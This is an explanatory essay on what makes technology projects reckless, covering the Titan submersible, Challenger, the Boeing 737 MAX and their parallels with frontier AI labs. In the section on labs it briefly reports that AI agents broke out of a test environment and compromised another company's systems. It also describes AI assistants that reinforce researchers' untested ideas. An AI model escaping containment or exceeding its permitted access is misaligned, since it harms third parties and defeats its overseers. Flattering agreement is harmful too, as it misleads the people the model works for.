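# What makes powerful technology projects reckless, and what keeps them correctable

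## What makes a technology project reckless rather than merely risky?

A technology project is reckless when the people in charge go ahead despite a serious and unjustified risk that they know of or have chosen not to look for. Lawyers, engineers and sociologists have written about this kind of recklessness, many in response to disasters in the 1980s: the gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the reactor accident at Chernobyl, both in 1986. Whether a project is reckless is now a question for frontier labs too, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time.

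Scholars disagree about how much of this history recklessness explains. The science-policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, observed that American theorists often attribute such failures to avoidable error, especially in large organisations. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck, by contrast, held that risk is endemic to how modern societies run their technology. If Beck is right, even careful people will cause some disasters, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove that anyone was reckless.

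### Risk, uncertainty, negligence, recklessness

Risk, in the narrow sense, is a chance of harm whose odds people can estimate, as an insurer estimates how many houses will burn next year. Under uncertainty, nobody can reliably estimate the odds of the outcomes, and perhaps nobody can even list them. Describing a project as risky or uncertain doesn't imply that anyone is to blame. A new kind of machine has no accident record, so its builders mostly face uncertainty.

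In criminal law, recklessness involves blame as well as risk. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The disregard must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act in his situation. Negligence involves the same sort of risk and a similarly gross departure, but the negligent person is unaware of a risk he should have seen.

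A driver is reckless if he sees a brake warning light at the top of a mountain road and takes his family down anyway because the hotel expects them by dinner. A driver who has ignored servicing for years and never notices the soft pedal is at most negligent, and one with sound brakes on the same road is only taking a risk. Lawyers could argue about exactly what a driver who had taped over the warning light was aware of, but the phrase "chosen not to look for" covers him. His case matters a good deal for organisations because they decide which tests to pay for.

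Recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk as well as awareness of it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state law modelled on the Code, quotes an example from the Code's drafters. A surgeon who performs an operation that she knows will very probably kill the patient is not reckless if she reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. The drafters admitted that they could not reduce this judgement to a formula without circular reasoning. A jury has to weigh the size of the risk, the purpose and the circumstances, and decide whether to condemn the conduct. A technology project rarely faces a jury before an accident, and until then the people who judge whether the risk is justified are often the people who want to go ahead.

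### A hard case: the Titan submersible

The American company OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, in a submersible called the Titan. On 18 June 2023 the Titan imploded, killing all five people aboard. Builders of deep-diving craft typically use a steel or titanium sphere for the hull, but OceanGate used a carbon-fibre cylinder capped with titanium domes. That choice alone was risky rather than reckless, because every new design is unproven at first.

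OceanGate did too little about what it did not know about the hull. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) found that the company never checked whether the finished cylinder matched the values its designers had assumed, so it did not know how long the hull would survive repeated dives to that depth. It relied instead on two monitoring systems. One recorded strain in the hull for analysis after each dive, but OceanGate analysed those data inconsistently. The other picked up acoustic signals and was supposed to warn the pilot in time to surface, but the company had not tested whether it would do so reliably.

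The Maritime Executive described a "loud bang" and abnormal strain readings from OceanGate's Titan submersible in 2022, a possible sign that layers of the hull were separating. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), OceanGate should have analysed and acted on the monitoring data during the 2022 expedition. It took no action and did no preventive maintenance before the next season. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* recounted that money was short and that the company left the vessel outdoors through a Canadian winter.

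OceanGate can't use the surgeon's excuse, because its passengers could have stayed ashore, and the company could have tested the hull further or built it from a material with a longer record at depth. It is harder to settle whether the chief executive, Stockton Rush, was aware of the danger. Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, reported that Rush had received repeated warnings. But he piloted the last dive himself, which suggests that he trusted the hull. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) lists "flawed analysis" of the monitoring data among the safety issues, which fits an honest mistake better than a choice to ignore the danger.

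The Coast Guard's board wrote that Rush "exhibited negligence" and might have faced criminal charges had he lived. Divernet's headline, *Reckless disregard for safety*, was stronger than that finding. There is a fairly good case for recklessness on the wider definition, since the company had data directly relevant to the hull and carried on without resolving the questions they raised, but that case depends on reading the omission as a choice.

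### Hubris in a person and in an organisation

Hubris is confidence in one's own judgement and control that exceeds the evidence for it. Gorichanaz (2024), in *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris*, defines humility as an accurate view of oneself, weaknesses included, and arrogance as presuming to have knowledge one lacks and trying to influence things outside one's control. He reserves "hubris" for arrogance that has ended in failure, as in Greek tragedy, so his definition applies only after a project has failed. Under the first definition, an outsider can check for hubris before launch by comparing confidence with evidence.

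Overconfidence can also make a leader look less blameworthy in law than doubt would. The Code treats a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability of it, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". Similarly, a leader who is sure enough of his machine may never become aware of the risk, and so never consciously disregard it, as recklessness requires.

Gorichanaz says that terms like arrogance can describe organisations and movements as well as people. They fit organisations because an organisation forms its own view of a hazard through the people it hires, the tests it funds, the reports that reach the top and how it treats people who object. Its decisions can be overconfident even when some of its staff are frightened. OceanGate's decisions did not reflect the doubts of David Lochridge, its former director of marine operations. According to The Jerusalem Post,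 he told investigators that he "knew that hull would fail" and that the company had fired him after he raised concerns.

OceanGate is an imperfect example of organisational hubris, though, because the firm's hubris is hard to tell apart from Rush's own. The Coast Guard's investigators wrote that he had "full control over every facet" of operations and engineering, as quoted in Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*. The Canadian investigators found broader causes in the company's structure and composition, its power dynamics, and social and psychological factors.

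### When the analysis itself overstates what is known

Jasanoff argued that formal risk assessment can cause overconfidence. Governments have developed predictive methods, such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, to manage technology even where uncertainty is high. She called these methods "technologies of hubris". Analysts who use them focus on what they can specify, so well-defined, short-term dangers get more attention than vague, long-term ones. The technical polish of the result also gives readers the false impression that it covers every possible risk.

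In her toxicology example, techniques for assessing chemical toxicity had grown steadily more refined but still assumed that people are exposed to one chemical at a time. People are actually exposed to many at once, over years, and some combinations do more harm than the individual chemicals would separately. Analysts had tended to set these effects aside as too messy. Making the techniques more precise doesn't correct the single-chemical assumption, and may well make the final figure look more trustworthy.

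Jasanoff added that the methods exclude people, because anyone whose objection does not fit the expert vocabulary has trouble raising it. Claims of objectivity also hide the judgements that went into framing the problem. Even a disaster may not change that framing. After Bhopal, where an American-designed factory released methyl isocyanate and killed thousands, the chemical industry improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk. But she wrote that it developed no new method for assessing what happens when a company moves a hazardous technology into a very different industrial culture.

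Jasanoff argues from examples. She did not measure how often formal assessments overstate what is known, or compare them with decisions made without any. The Titan is partly a counterexample, because OceanGate needed much more ordinary engineering analysis. But the Titan's monitoring systems fit her description rather well. They produced data about a hull whose strength nobody had validated, and the company treated the data as a safeguard.

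### Collingridge's dilemma

Predicting a technology's effects is unreliable, and correcting the technology once those effects appear is difficult too. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote his statement of the problem in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early on, people can still control a technology, but they don't know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge used the term entrenchment for what has happened by then: other things have developed around the technology and must change if it does.

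Part of his answer was to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to put right, which he called corrigible. From case studies that included system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, he drew four features that make a technology hard to correct:

- Long lead time: years pass between the decision and the first working unit, so the builders discover a mistake long after they have committed themselves to it.
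- Large unit size: each plant or vehicle is a big share of the whole, so the operators cannot experiment on a small one or shut down a faulty one without losing a lot.
- High capital cost: the owners spend most of the money before anything runs, and to abandon the project is to write that money off.
- Dependence on special infrastructure: the technology needs sites, equipment or networks that serve little else, so a change of course strands those too.

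The same features can bring economies of scale, which is why sensible people choose them. The drawbacks appear only if the decision turns out to be wrong. Funding can also encourage this choice. Gorichanaz reports the designer Don Norman's observation that money is often easier to get for one large project than for many small ones.

Building a large system can also create the evidence that seems to justify it. Collingridge called one example from energy planning the hedging circle. Planners forecast high growth in demand and build enough supply to meet it, just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and demand rises, so the forecast looks sound.

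Genus and Stirling raise several difficulties with Collingridge's approach. He wanted decisions that people can take in small steps, but problems such as climate change seem to call for fast and broad action. He also never said how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would influence it. And the two halves of the dilemma, knowledge and control, need not change together. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats the conditions for each separately. Its harder cases include "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which are not much like a power station. This suggests that Collingridge's four features are an incomplete checklist.

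The dilemma clarifies what recklessness means. At the start of a project, the builders cannot consciously disregard a harm that nobody has identified. But they can know that the technology's effects are uncertain and that it will be very hard to undo. They disregard that knowledge if they commit to such a form without a strong reason when a more correctable one is available.

### Five conditions and a possible chain

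Five conditions may help to explain why capable organisations end up in that position:

1. Missing outside feedback: the project gets little information about its effects or errors from people who do not gain from its going ahead.
2. Misplaced priorities: schedule, money or prestige pushes safety aside.
3. Heavy risk-taking: the developers accept gambles that others, including those who would bear the harm, might refuse.
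4. Unchecked speed and scale: the project grows faster than anyone can find and fix its faults.
5. No stopping points: there is no place where someone with the authority to do so can halt or reverse the project at bearable cost.

The causes of recklessness could reinforce one another. A company that hears mainly from its own supporters takes early success as proof that it is in control. Safety work then looks like waste, and managers spend the money on finishing sooner instead. With fewer checks they take bigger risks, and when a few of those succeed they build faster and larger. By then customers, investors and suppliers depend on the project too much for anyone to stop it. Acting on an outside warning would now mean heavy losses, which gives the company another reason not to listen.

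This chain is a hypothesis, and the Titan case supports only parts of it. OceanGate dismissed a critic, went without the customary independent review and let financial pressure determine how it stored the hull. But scale played little part. The NTSB valued the submersible and its launch system at about 4.2 million dollars, far less than a reactor or a shuttle. After damage came to light in the first carbon-fibre cylinder in 2019, OceanGate stopped and rebuilt the vessel with a new one. It could presumably have paused again in 2022, but it carried on.

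The five conditions may instead share a single cause. A domineering leader, for example, could produce the silence, the thin budgets and the gambles all at once, and then fixing the first condition would not prevent the rest. Studying disasters alone cannot settle this, because investigators look for faults after a disaster and usually find some. Better evidence would come from comparisons with projects that had the same conditions and came to no harm, and with projects where someone fixed one condition, for example by restoring outside review, to see whether the later ones improved.

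## How does a lack of outside feedback turn success into overconfidence?

People who do a job many times and see the results usually get better at it. If the results are hidden, slow or misleading, they can become more confident without getting any better. A project that gets little outside feedback runs this risk. Its staff mostly see that nothing has gone wrong yet, and after enough successes they start to take that as evidence that the project is under control.

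### When experience teaches and when it misleads

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition turned out to be flawed, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions were good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trustworthy intuition. The environment has to be regular, so that reliable cues come before the outcomes, and the person needs long practice in it, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

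Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions fairly well. Researchers found that these nurses could detect a life-threatening infection in a baby before blood tests came back positive. The infection has real early signs, and the nurse soon learns whether she was right. People who make long-range political forecasts meet neither condition, and the highly educated experts in one large study did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

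Feedback can also be fast and clear but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. His results made him look like an excellent diagnostician. Someone who compared his ward with a colleague's could have seen the problem.

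Novel technology tends to meet neither condition. A new design has few predecessors to learn from, and its developers often change it between one use and the next, so a cue that was reliable last year may be useless now. The worst failures are rare or take years to appear, and until one does, developers usually see nothing go wrong whether they were careful or careless.

Developers who lack outside feedback can still have real skill at some of their tasks and not at others, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise." A rocket team might get quick, clear results about thrust and become expert on it, then feel just as confident about how the whole vehicle might fail. People can't easily notice this in themselves, because their confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together and much less on how good it is. Those who succeed by luck are prone to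 what Kahneman and Klein call an illusion of skill.

Overconfidence is not inevitable, though. Kahneman and Klein say that engineers and weather forecasters typically resist giving opinions outside their competence. Feedback also doesn't always reduce overconfidence. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school indicated that the assessments had negligible value, but he remained just as convinced that he understood each candidate.

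### Learning when results come late

*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports an experiment in which people ran a simulated service company. Each simulated quarter, they set the staff's pay and how complex the work was. They could succeed with either a "low road" of low pay and simple, standardised tasks or a "high road" of higher pay and more demanding work. The high road was 50% more profitable in the long run, but the money had to be spent before the benefits came.

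The researchers randomly assigned participants to short or long delays between decisions and consequences, and to results with or without random noise. Everyone played four practice rounds of 24 quarters and then chose a final strategy, with an incentive to find the best long-term one. Of 859 recruits, a third passed a screening test for attention and understanding, and 249 of those completed the experiment attentively.

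Long delays led people towards the low road. Their final strategies scored 3,448 lower on average on the paper's performance measure, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Noise alone lowered scores by 1,603, and its effect largely disappeared when delays were long. But the statistical model accounted for only 7% of the variation in performance, even with age, education and experience included, so delay doesn't explain most of the differences between players.

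Safety work resembles the high road because it costs money now and its benefits come later, if they are visible at all. However, the experiment was not about safety, and its participants came from an online labour market. Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, also simulated a service firm, and their participants included experienced managers. Longer delays also pushed the managers towards whatever brought quick returns. The managers were more confident in their prior beliefs, so they did worse than ordinary participants when the simulated business did not work as they expected. A company that puts its most experienced people in charge of something unfamiliar may have the same problem.

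Repetition may not fix the problem. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) had 122 students, mostly MBA students, manage a new product through ten simulated years. Each quarter, the students set the price and a target for production capacity, and new capacity took about a year to arrive. They were assigned five games, which varied in the strength of word of mouth and the product's lifetime. Their average results improved with practice, but strong feedback effects in the market hurt their performance as much at the end as at the start. This suggests that they had improved without learning how the game worked.

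Better information is only part of the answer. Rahmandad, Denrell and Prelec (2021), in *What makes dynamic strategic problems difficult?*, found that people did poorly at these problems even with complete information. This is partly because people reason badly about delayed effects, and an outside critic may well do no better.

### Near misses that look like successes

Feedback can fail because it arrives late, or because people misread it. A near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but by luck did not, should warn an organisation of a risk without the harm of a disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes.

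In Dillon and Tinsley's first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a mission success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager who had failed. Luck was the main difference between the near miss and the failure, so the gap between those two ratings mostly reflected luck.

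In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave participants failure data for a vehicle whose wheels could suffer damage, and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Participants then made daily operating decisions, with payoffs that depended on the results. Those who had read about near misses chose the riskier option more often, because the situation felt safer to them.

That is not necessarily a mistake. If a machine survives a storm, that is some evidence that it can survive storms, and a sensible person would lower her estimate of the danger a little. Dillon and Tinsley therefore separated felt risk from calculated statistical risk, and they linked the riskier choices to the drop in felt risk.

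Whether a near miss leads to complacency or action also depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied this in situations such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. According to its abstract, quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015), people underestimate later danger when they see the near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and are more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

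NASA's record suggests that managers can influence whether staff treat near misses as warnings or as successes. Before the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, foam debris had struck the orbiter on at least seven launches, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. The article describes research by Madsen, who found that NASA catalogued near misses better and made more use of them when its leaders stressed safety and the significance of the projects. Columbia was lost in a period when staff reported few near misses.

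### Challenger

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the Challenger accident to develop the idea of normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safety norms because nothing bad has yet followed. Her account is unsettling because this happened even though hardly anyone broke a rule.

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, kept hot gas from escaping. By design, the gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring. They judged the erosion an acceptable risk because they calculated that a ring could lose more material than this one had and still seal, and because there was a backup if the primary failed.

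The damage came back, and sometimes it was worse. In 1982 NASA formally stopped counting the second ring as a dependable backup, but engineers went on treating it as one. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had blown past primary rings. That spring they found erosion on a backup ring too. NASA placed a constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight. At every step, somebody presented a technical argument to review boards. The engineers had gone from believing that the rings should not erode to believing that they eroded within limits the engineers understood, and each flight that returned safely seemed to confirm the new belief.

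On the evening of 27 January 1986, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching the next morning in an emergency teleconference with NASA. They recommended waiting until the seals were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier flight, 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the evidence, partly because a seal had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and recommended launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

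Normally a contractor had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, testified that this time the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) attributes this reversal to a launch schedule that had already slipped several times.

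Successes can be very informative if someone checks the conditions under which they happened. The discussion that night centred on flights with damaged seals, and among those alone temperature seems to make little difference. Better evidence was available from the undamaged flights, which the presidential commission on the accident later included. All four flights with seals at 63°F or below had seal damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

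Whether this was recklessness depends on what the people in charge believed. Vaughan argued that competent people sincerely thought the launch was safe, and she rejected the idea that they were "amoral calculators" who knowingly put the schedule ahead of lives. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, put more weight on what people already knew, writing that the hazards behind such disasters were familiar and that organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. The two accounts are partly compatible, because knowledge of the O-ring risk was scattered among teams at NASA and its contractors. But the managers on the call had just heard a direct warning. Their decision that evening comes closer to going ahead despite a known risk, although hubris seems to describe the years of drift before it.

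### How little 24 successful flights prove

Challenger was flying the shuttle program's 25th mission, and the previous 24 had returned safely. If each flight has the same chance of disaster, p, independent of the others, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24.

To find the highest failure rate that this record leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

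The 95% upper bound is therefore about 11.7% per flight, or roughly one disaster in every eight or nine launches. After n successes and no failures, the bound is approximately 3/n, which gives 12.5% here, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

In an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman, a commission member, examined how NASA estimated reliability. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that management's figure would mean launching a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expecting to lose one.

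The flight record gave little basis for choosing between these estimates. The chance of 24 safe flights was about 79% if the engineers were right and 99.98% if management was right, a ratio of only 1.27 in management's favour. It would take 299 safe flights in a row to bring the 95% upper bound on the risk per flight down to 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to bring it down to 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, about 1 in 68, although it had redesigned the booster joint after the first loss.

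Even the 11.7% bound may be too low for the 25th launch, because it assumes that all flights face the same conditions, and that launch was much colder than any before it. The count also includes flights with eroded seals as ordinary successes. The erosion gave managers direct physical evidence of how the boosters might fail, which was far more informative than the number of safe landings.

### Doubts that never reach the top

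Thiokol's engineers spoke up, but many employees don't. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003) and found that most had kept a concern from a supervisor. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them in a bad light, which would damage relationships they valued. The sample is too small to show how common silence is across industry, and most of the concerns weren't about safety, but this fear is ordinary enough that it probably keeps people quiet in engineering firms too. In a NASA magazine (2013), the practitioner Frederick Manzer also argued that fear may cause employees to hide the truth, though his essay offers opinion rather than measurement.

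If staff stay silent, managers can mistake the silence for agreement. Kroll and colleagues list cultures of "no bad news" among the preconditions of disaster that they consider widespread in information technology. Kahneman and Klein describe how organisations gradually suppress doubts and objections as they commit to a major plan. They recommend Klein's premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously. Each member takes two minutes to write down the reasons, then everyone reads them out, starting with the leader. People find more faults when they take the failure as certain, and critics no longer look disloyal. The exercise can only bring out what somebody in the room already suspects, so it does little to make up for missing outside feedback.

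AI assistants may add a new kind of agreement from inside. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, argue that researchers who work with AI can grow more confident in an idea without having scrutinised it any further. They describe three ways for this to happen:

- Recursive reinforcement: a researcher offers a tentative premise, the assistant elaborates on it, and the researcher puts the elaboration into the next prompt as if somebody had established it.
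- Loss of provenance: a published finding, the researcher's reading of it and the assistant's suggestion merge until nobody can say which was which.
- Miscalibrated reliance: the researcher trusts the assistant more, or less, than its performance on that task deserves.

They call the checking that remains undone "verification debt". They say it builds up when people carry unchecked contributions into later claims and decisions. The O-ring case is fairly similar, because each judgement there also rested on an earlier one that engineers had stopped questioning.

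The evidence here is indirect. Celik and Al-Hashimi's perspective article draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiments. In the experiments they cite on agreeable AI responses, people received advice about personal relationships and became more convinced that they were right. They also cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, but they acknowledge that the survey can't show that confidence was the cause. They propose that researchers pause before consequential decisions to check the claim against a source, test or observation outside the conversation. They say the benefits of this pause still need to be evaluated.

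### Do frontier labs show the same pattern?

Barkett and colleagues argue that the organisations building advanced AI are predisposed to drift as NASA did. They identify four mechanisms from earlier research and from three disasters: Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Commercial rivalry between labs and strategic rivalry between the United States and China create production pressure, which makes a safety evaluation that might delay a release look like an obstacle. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof in AI has already shifted to those who urge caution, as it did on the eve of the Challenger launch. They support this mostly with the literature on AI races, not with records of how labs decided on particular releases.

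The mechanism most like the O-ring case is "false assurance from prior success." A lab releases a model that passed its tests, nothing terrible happens, and people take this as proof that both the model and the tests were sound. They then carry that assumption over to the next, more capable model. This inference is weak, as the calculation used for the shuttle shows. After ten releases without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per release is still about 26%, and that assumes the models are alike, which they are not.

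Labs can fairly reply that a popular model has so many conversations that its developer can learn quickly about common, visible faults. That feedback is much better than anything NASA had, but it may be no better when faults are rare or hidden. A lab that is good at fixing the common faults could easily overestimate how well it understands the others. Barkett and colleagues point to an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at another company. This happened during evaluation, so a record of trouble-free public releases would have given little warning.

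"Structural secrecy" means that the division of labour and the chain of reporting stop safety information from reaching the people who could act on it, even if no one is deliberately hiding it. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling minor anomalies informally, without systematic reports. When a relief valve stuck open, they faced contradictory readings that their training had not covered. Barkett and colleagues argue that safety teams, product teams and leaders in AI labs work with different information and incentives, and that a team that attacks a model to find its faults may document them without having any power over the release. They cite the public resignations of safety researchers as evidence. Those resignations show that some insiders thought leaders had given their concerns too little weight, though people who leave in protest are not a random sample of staff.

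Independent oversight erodes as a regulator grows closer to the industry it regulates. For example, Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. AI companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety policies, so they had less independent oversight to begin with. Barkett and colleagues add that expertise concentrates among the people building the technology, which makes it harder each year for outsiders to check their work.

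All three cases behind these parallels ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms operate and "not how often they end in failure". Perhaps most organisations with schedule pressure, past good luck and imperfect reporting never have a catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare, but a review of studies about normalisation of deviance is likely to find it. An estimate of the danger would also have to count the organisations that drifted and came to no harm.

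The analogy is also loose in places. Barkett and colleagues say that mechanisms which appeared singly in the historical cases appear together in AI, but their account of Challenger includes both schedule pressure and false assurance, and they also say that all three cases shared the whole pattern. They concede that people in AI safety are far more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness won't prevent drift if the organisation's structure stays the same, but they admit this is easier to assert than to verify.

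Barkett and colleagues also concede that resignations and revised safety policies are consistent with labs learning under difficult conditions, rather than normalising deviance. To distinguish the two explanations, they suggest that researchers could collect each lab's successive safety policies and compare the dates and direction of the changes with outside events. If a lab is learning, its revisions should follow new safety findings and make its thresholds stronger or more precise. If it is normalising deviance, the wording should grow more permissive over time, and the changes should follow moves by competitors. They leave this test to future work, though it would be feasible because the policies are public.

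## How do an organisation's priorities drift away from safety?

An organisation can neglect safety without being overconfident. Its staff may understand a danger well and still spend less time on it each year because their managers measure and reward other work. Schedules, budgets, customers and rivals push the organisation to keep output moving. Staff feel this production pressure through their pay, targets and chances of promotion.

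### Why rewards pull effort away from safety

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer hires someone to do several tasks. She can't observe how much effort goes into each, only measurements of the results, which are accurate for some tasks and poor or missing for others. If she pays for the results she can measure, the employee works harder on those tasks and may take the effort from the rest. For example, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores have a reason to drill for the test and neglect creative thinking.

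Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and, left alone, would spend 20 on new features and 20 looking for faults. Each hour on features earns the company $100. Each of the first 20 hours a week on faults avoids $200 in expected accident losses, but nobody can see those savings. The company now offers her a $20 bonus for each hour of feature work. She dislikes neglecting faults, and switching d hours from faults to features bothers her as much as losing d² dollars would. Her net gain from the switch is 20d − d², which is largest at d = 10, so she switches ten hours.

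| Per week | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on features | 20 | 30 |
| Hours on faults | 20 | 10 |
| Earnings from features | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Bonus paid | $0 | $600 |
| Accident losses avoided (unseen) | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Real value to the company | $6,000 | $4,400 |

The company's accounts show a gain of $400 a week, although the company is $1,600 worse off. The accident may be years away, and until then a manager could reasonably conclude that the bonus works.

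Holmström and Milgrom derived the best bonus, b, for the case where the employer can measure only the first of two tasks:

b = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The C terms describe how burdensome effort becomes as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ is positive when effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. The denominator shrinks the bonus if the measurement is noisy (σ²) and the employee dislikes risk (r). The numerator subtracts the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus displaces. In the example, an hour of features worth $100 displaces an hour of fault-finding worth $200, so the company should pay no bonus.

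Another remedy in the paper is to divide the jobs. One employee does the measurable work under strong incentives, and another, on a fixed salary, does the work that is hard to measure. This is an economic argument for separate safety staff. Measuring safety badly may not help much, since people then work to improve the measurement rather than safety. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations where staff carry out risk-management activities for their own sake, with little connection to the actual risk.

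In the model, the employer wants safety but pays for the wrong things. But a company's leaders also face similar incentives, because investors and customers can see deliveries and revenue far more easily than a margin of safety.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with engines that burned much less fuel. By the summer of 2011 American Airlines, a longtime, loyal Boeing customer, was about to order it in large numbers. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but that year it decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced what followed in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

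Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training. Boeing therefore knew what missing this goal would cost it on each Southwest aircraft, but nobody had put a dollar value on a pilot's ability to cope with a software fault.

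The new engines were larger, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The first version activated only when both the g-force and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air were high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then revealed poor handling at low speed too. In 2016 Boeing removed the g-force condition and let the software move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, repeatedly if the measured angle stayed high. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

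Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around this software. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system had worked well on its KC-46 military tanker, but the tanker's version compared readings from two sensors.

The House committee found that Boeing employees had come across the danger several times:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis went on assuming that pilots would react within about four seconds.
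- In 2013 employees discussed describing MCAS as an extension of an existing system, because a new function might bring more certification work and training.
- In 2015 an engineer asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed.

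The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. Some of them knew about the ten-second result, and the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. Boeing surveyed the delegated employees in 2016, two years before the first crash. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

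On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor by about 21 degrees, and its false readings caused the aircraft's MCAS software to force the nose down repeatedly. Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet.

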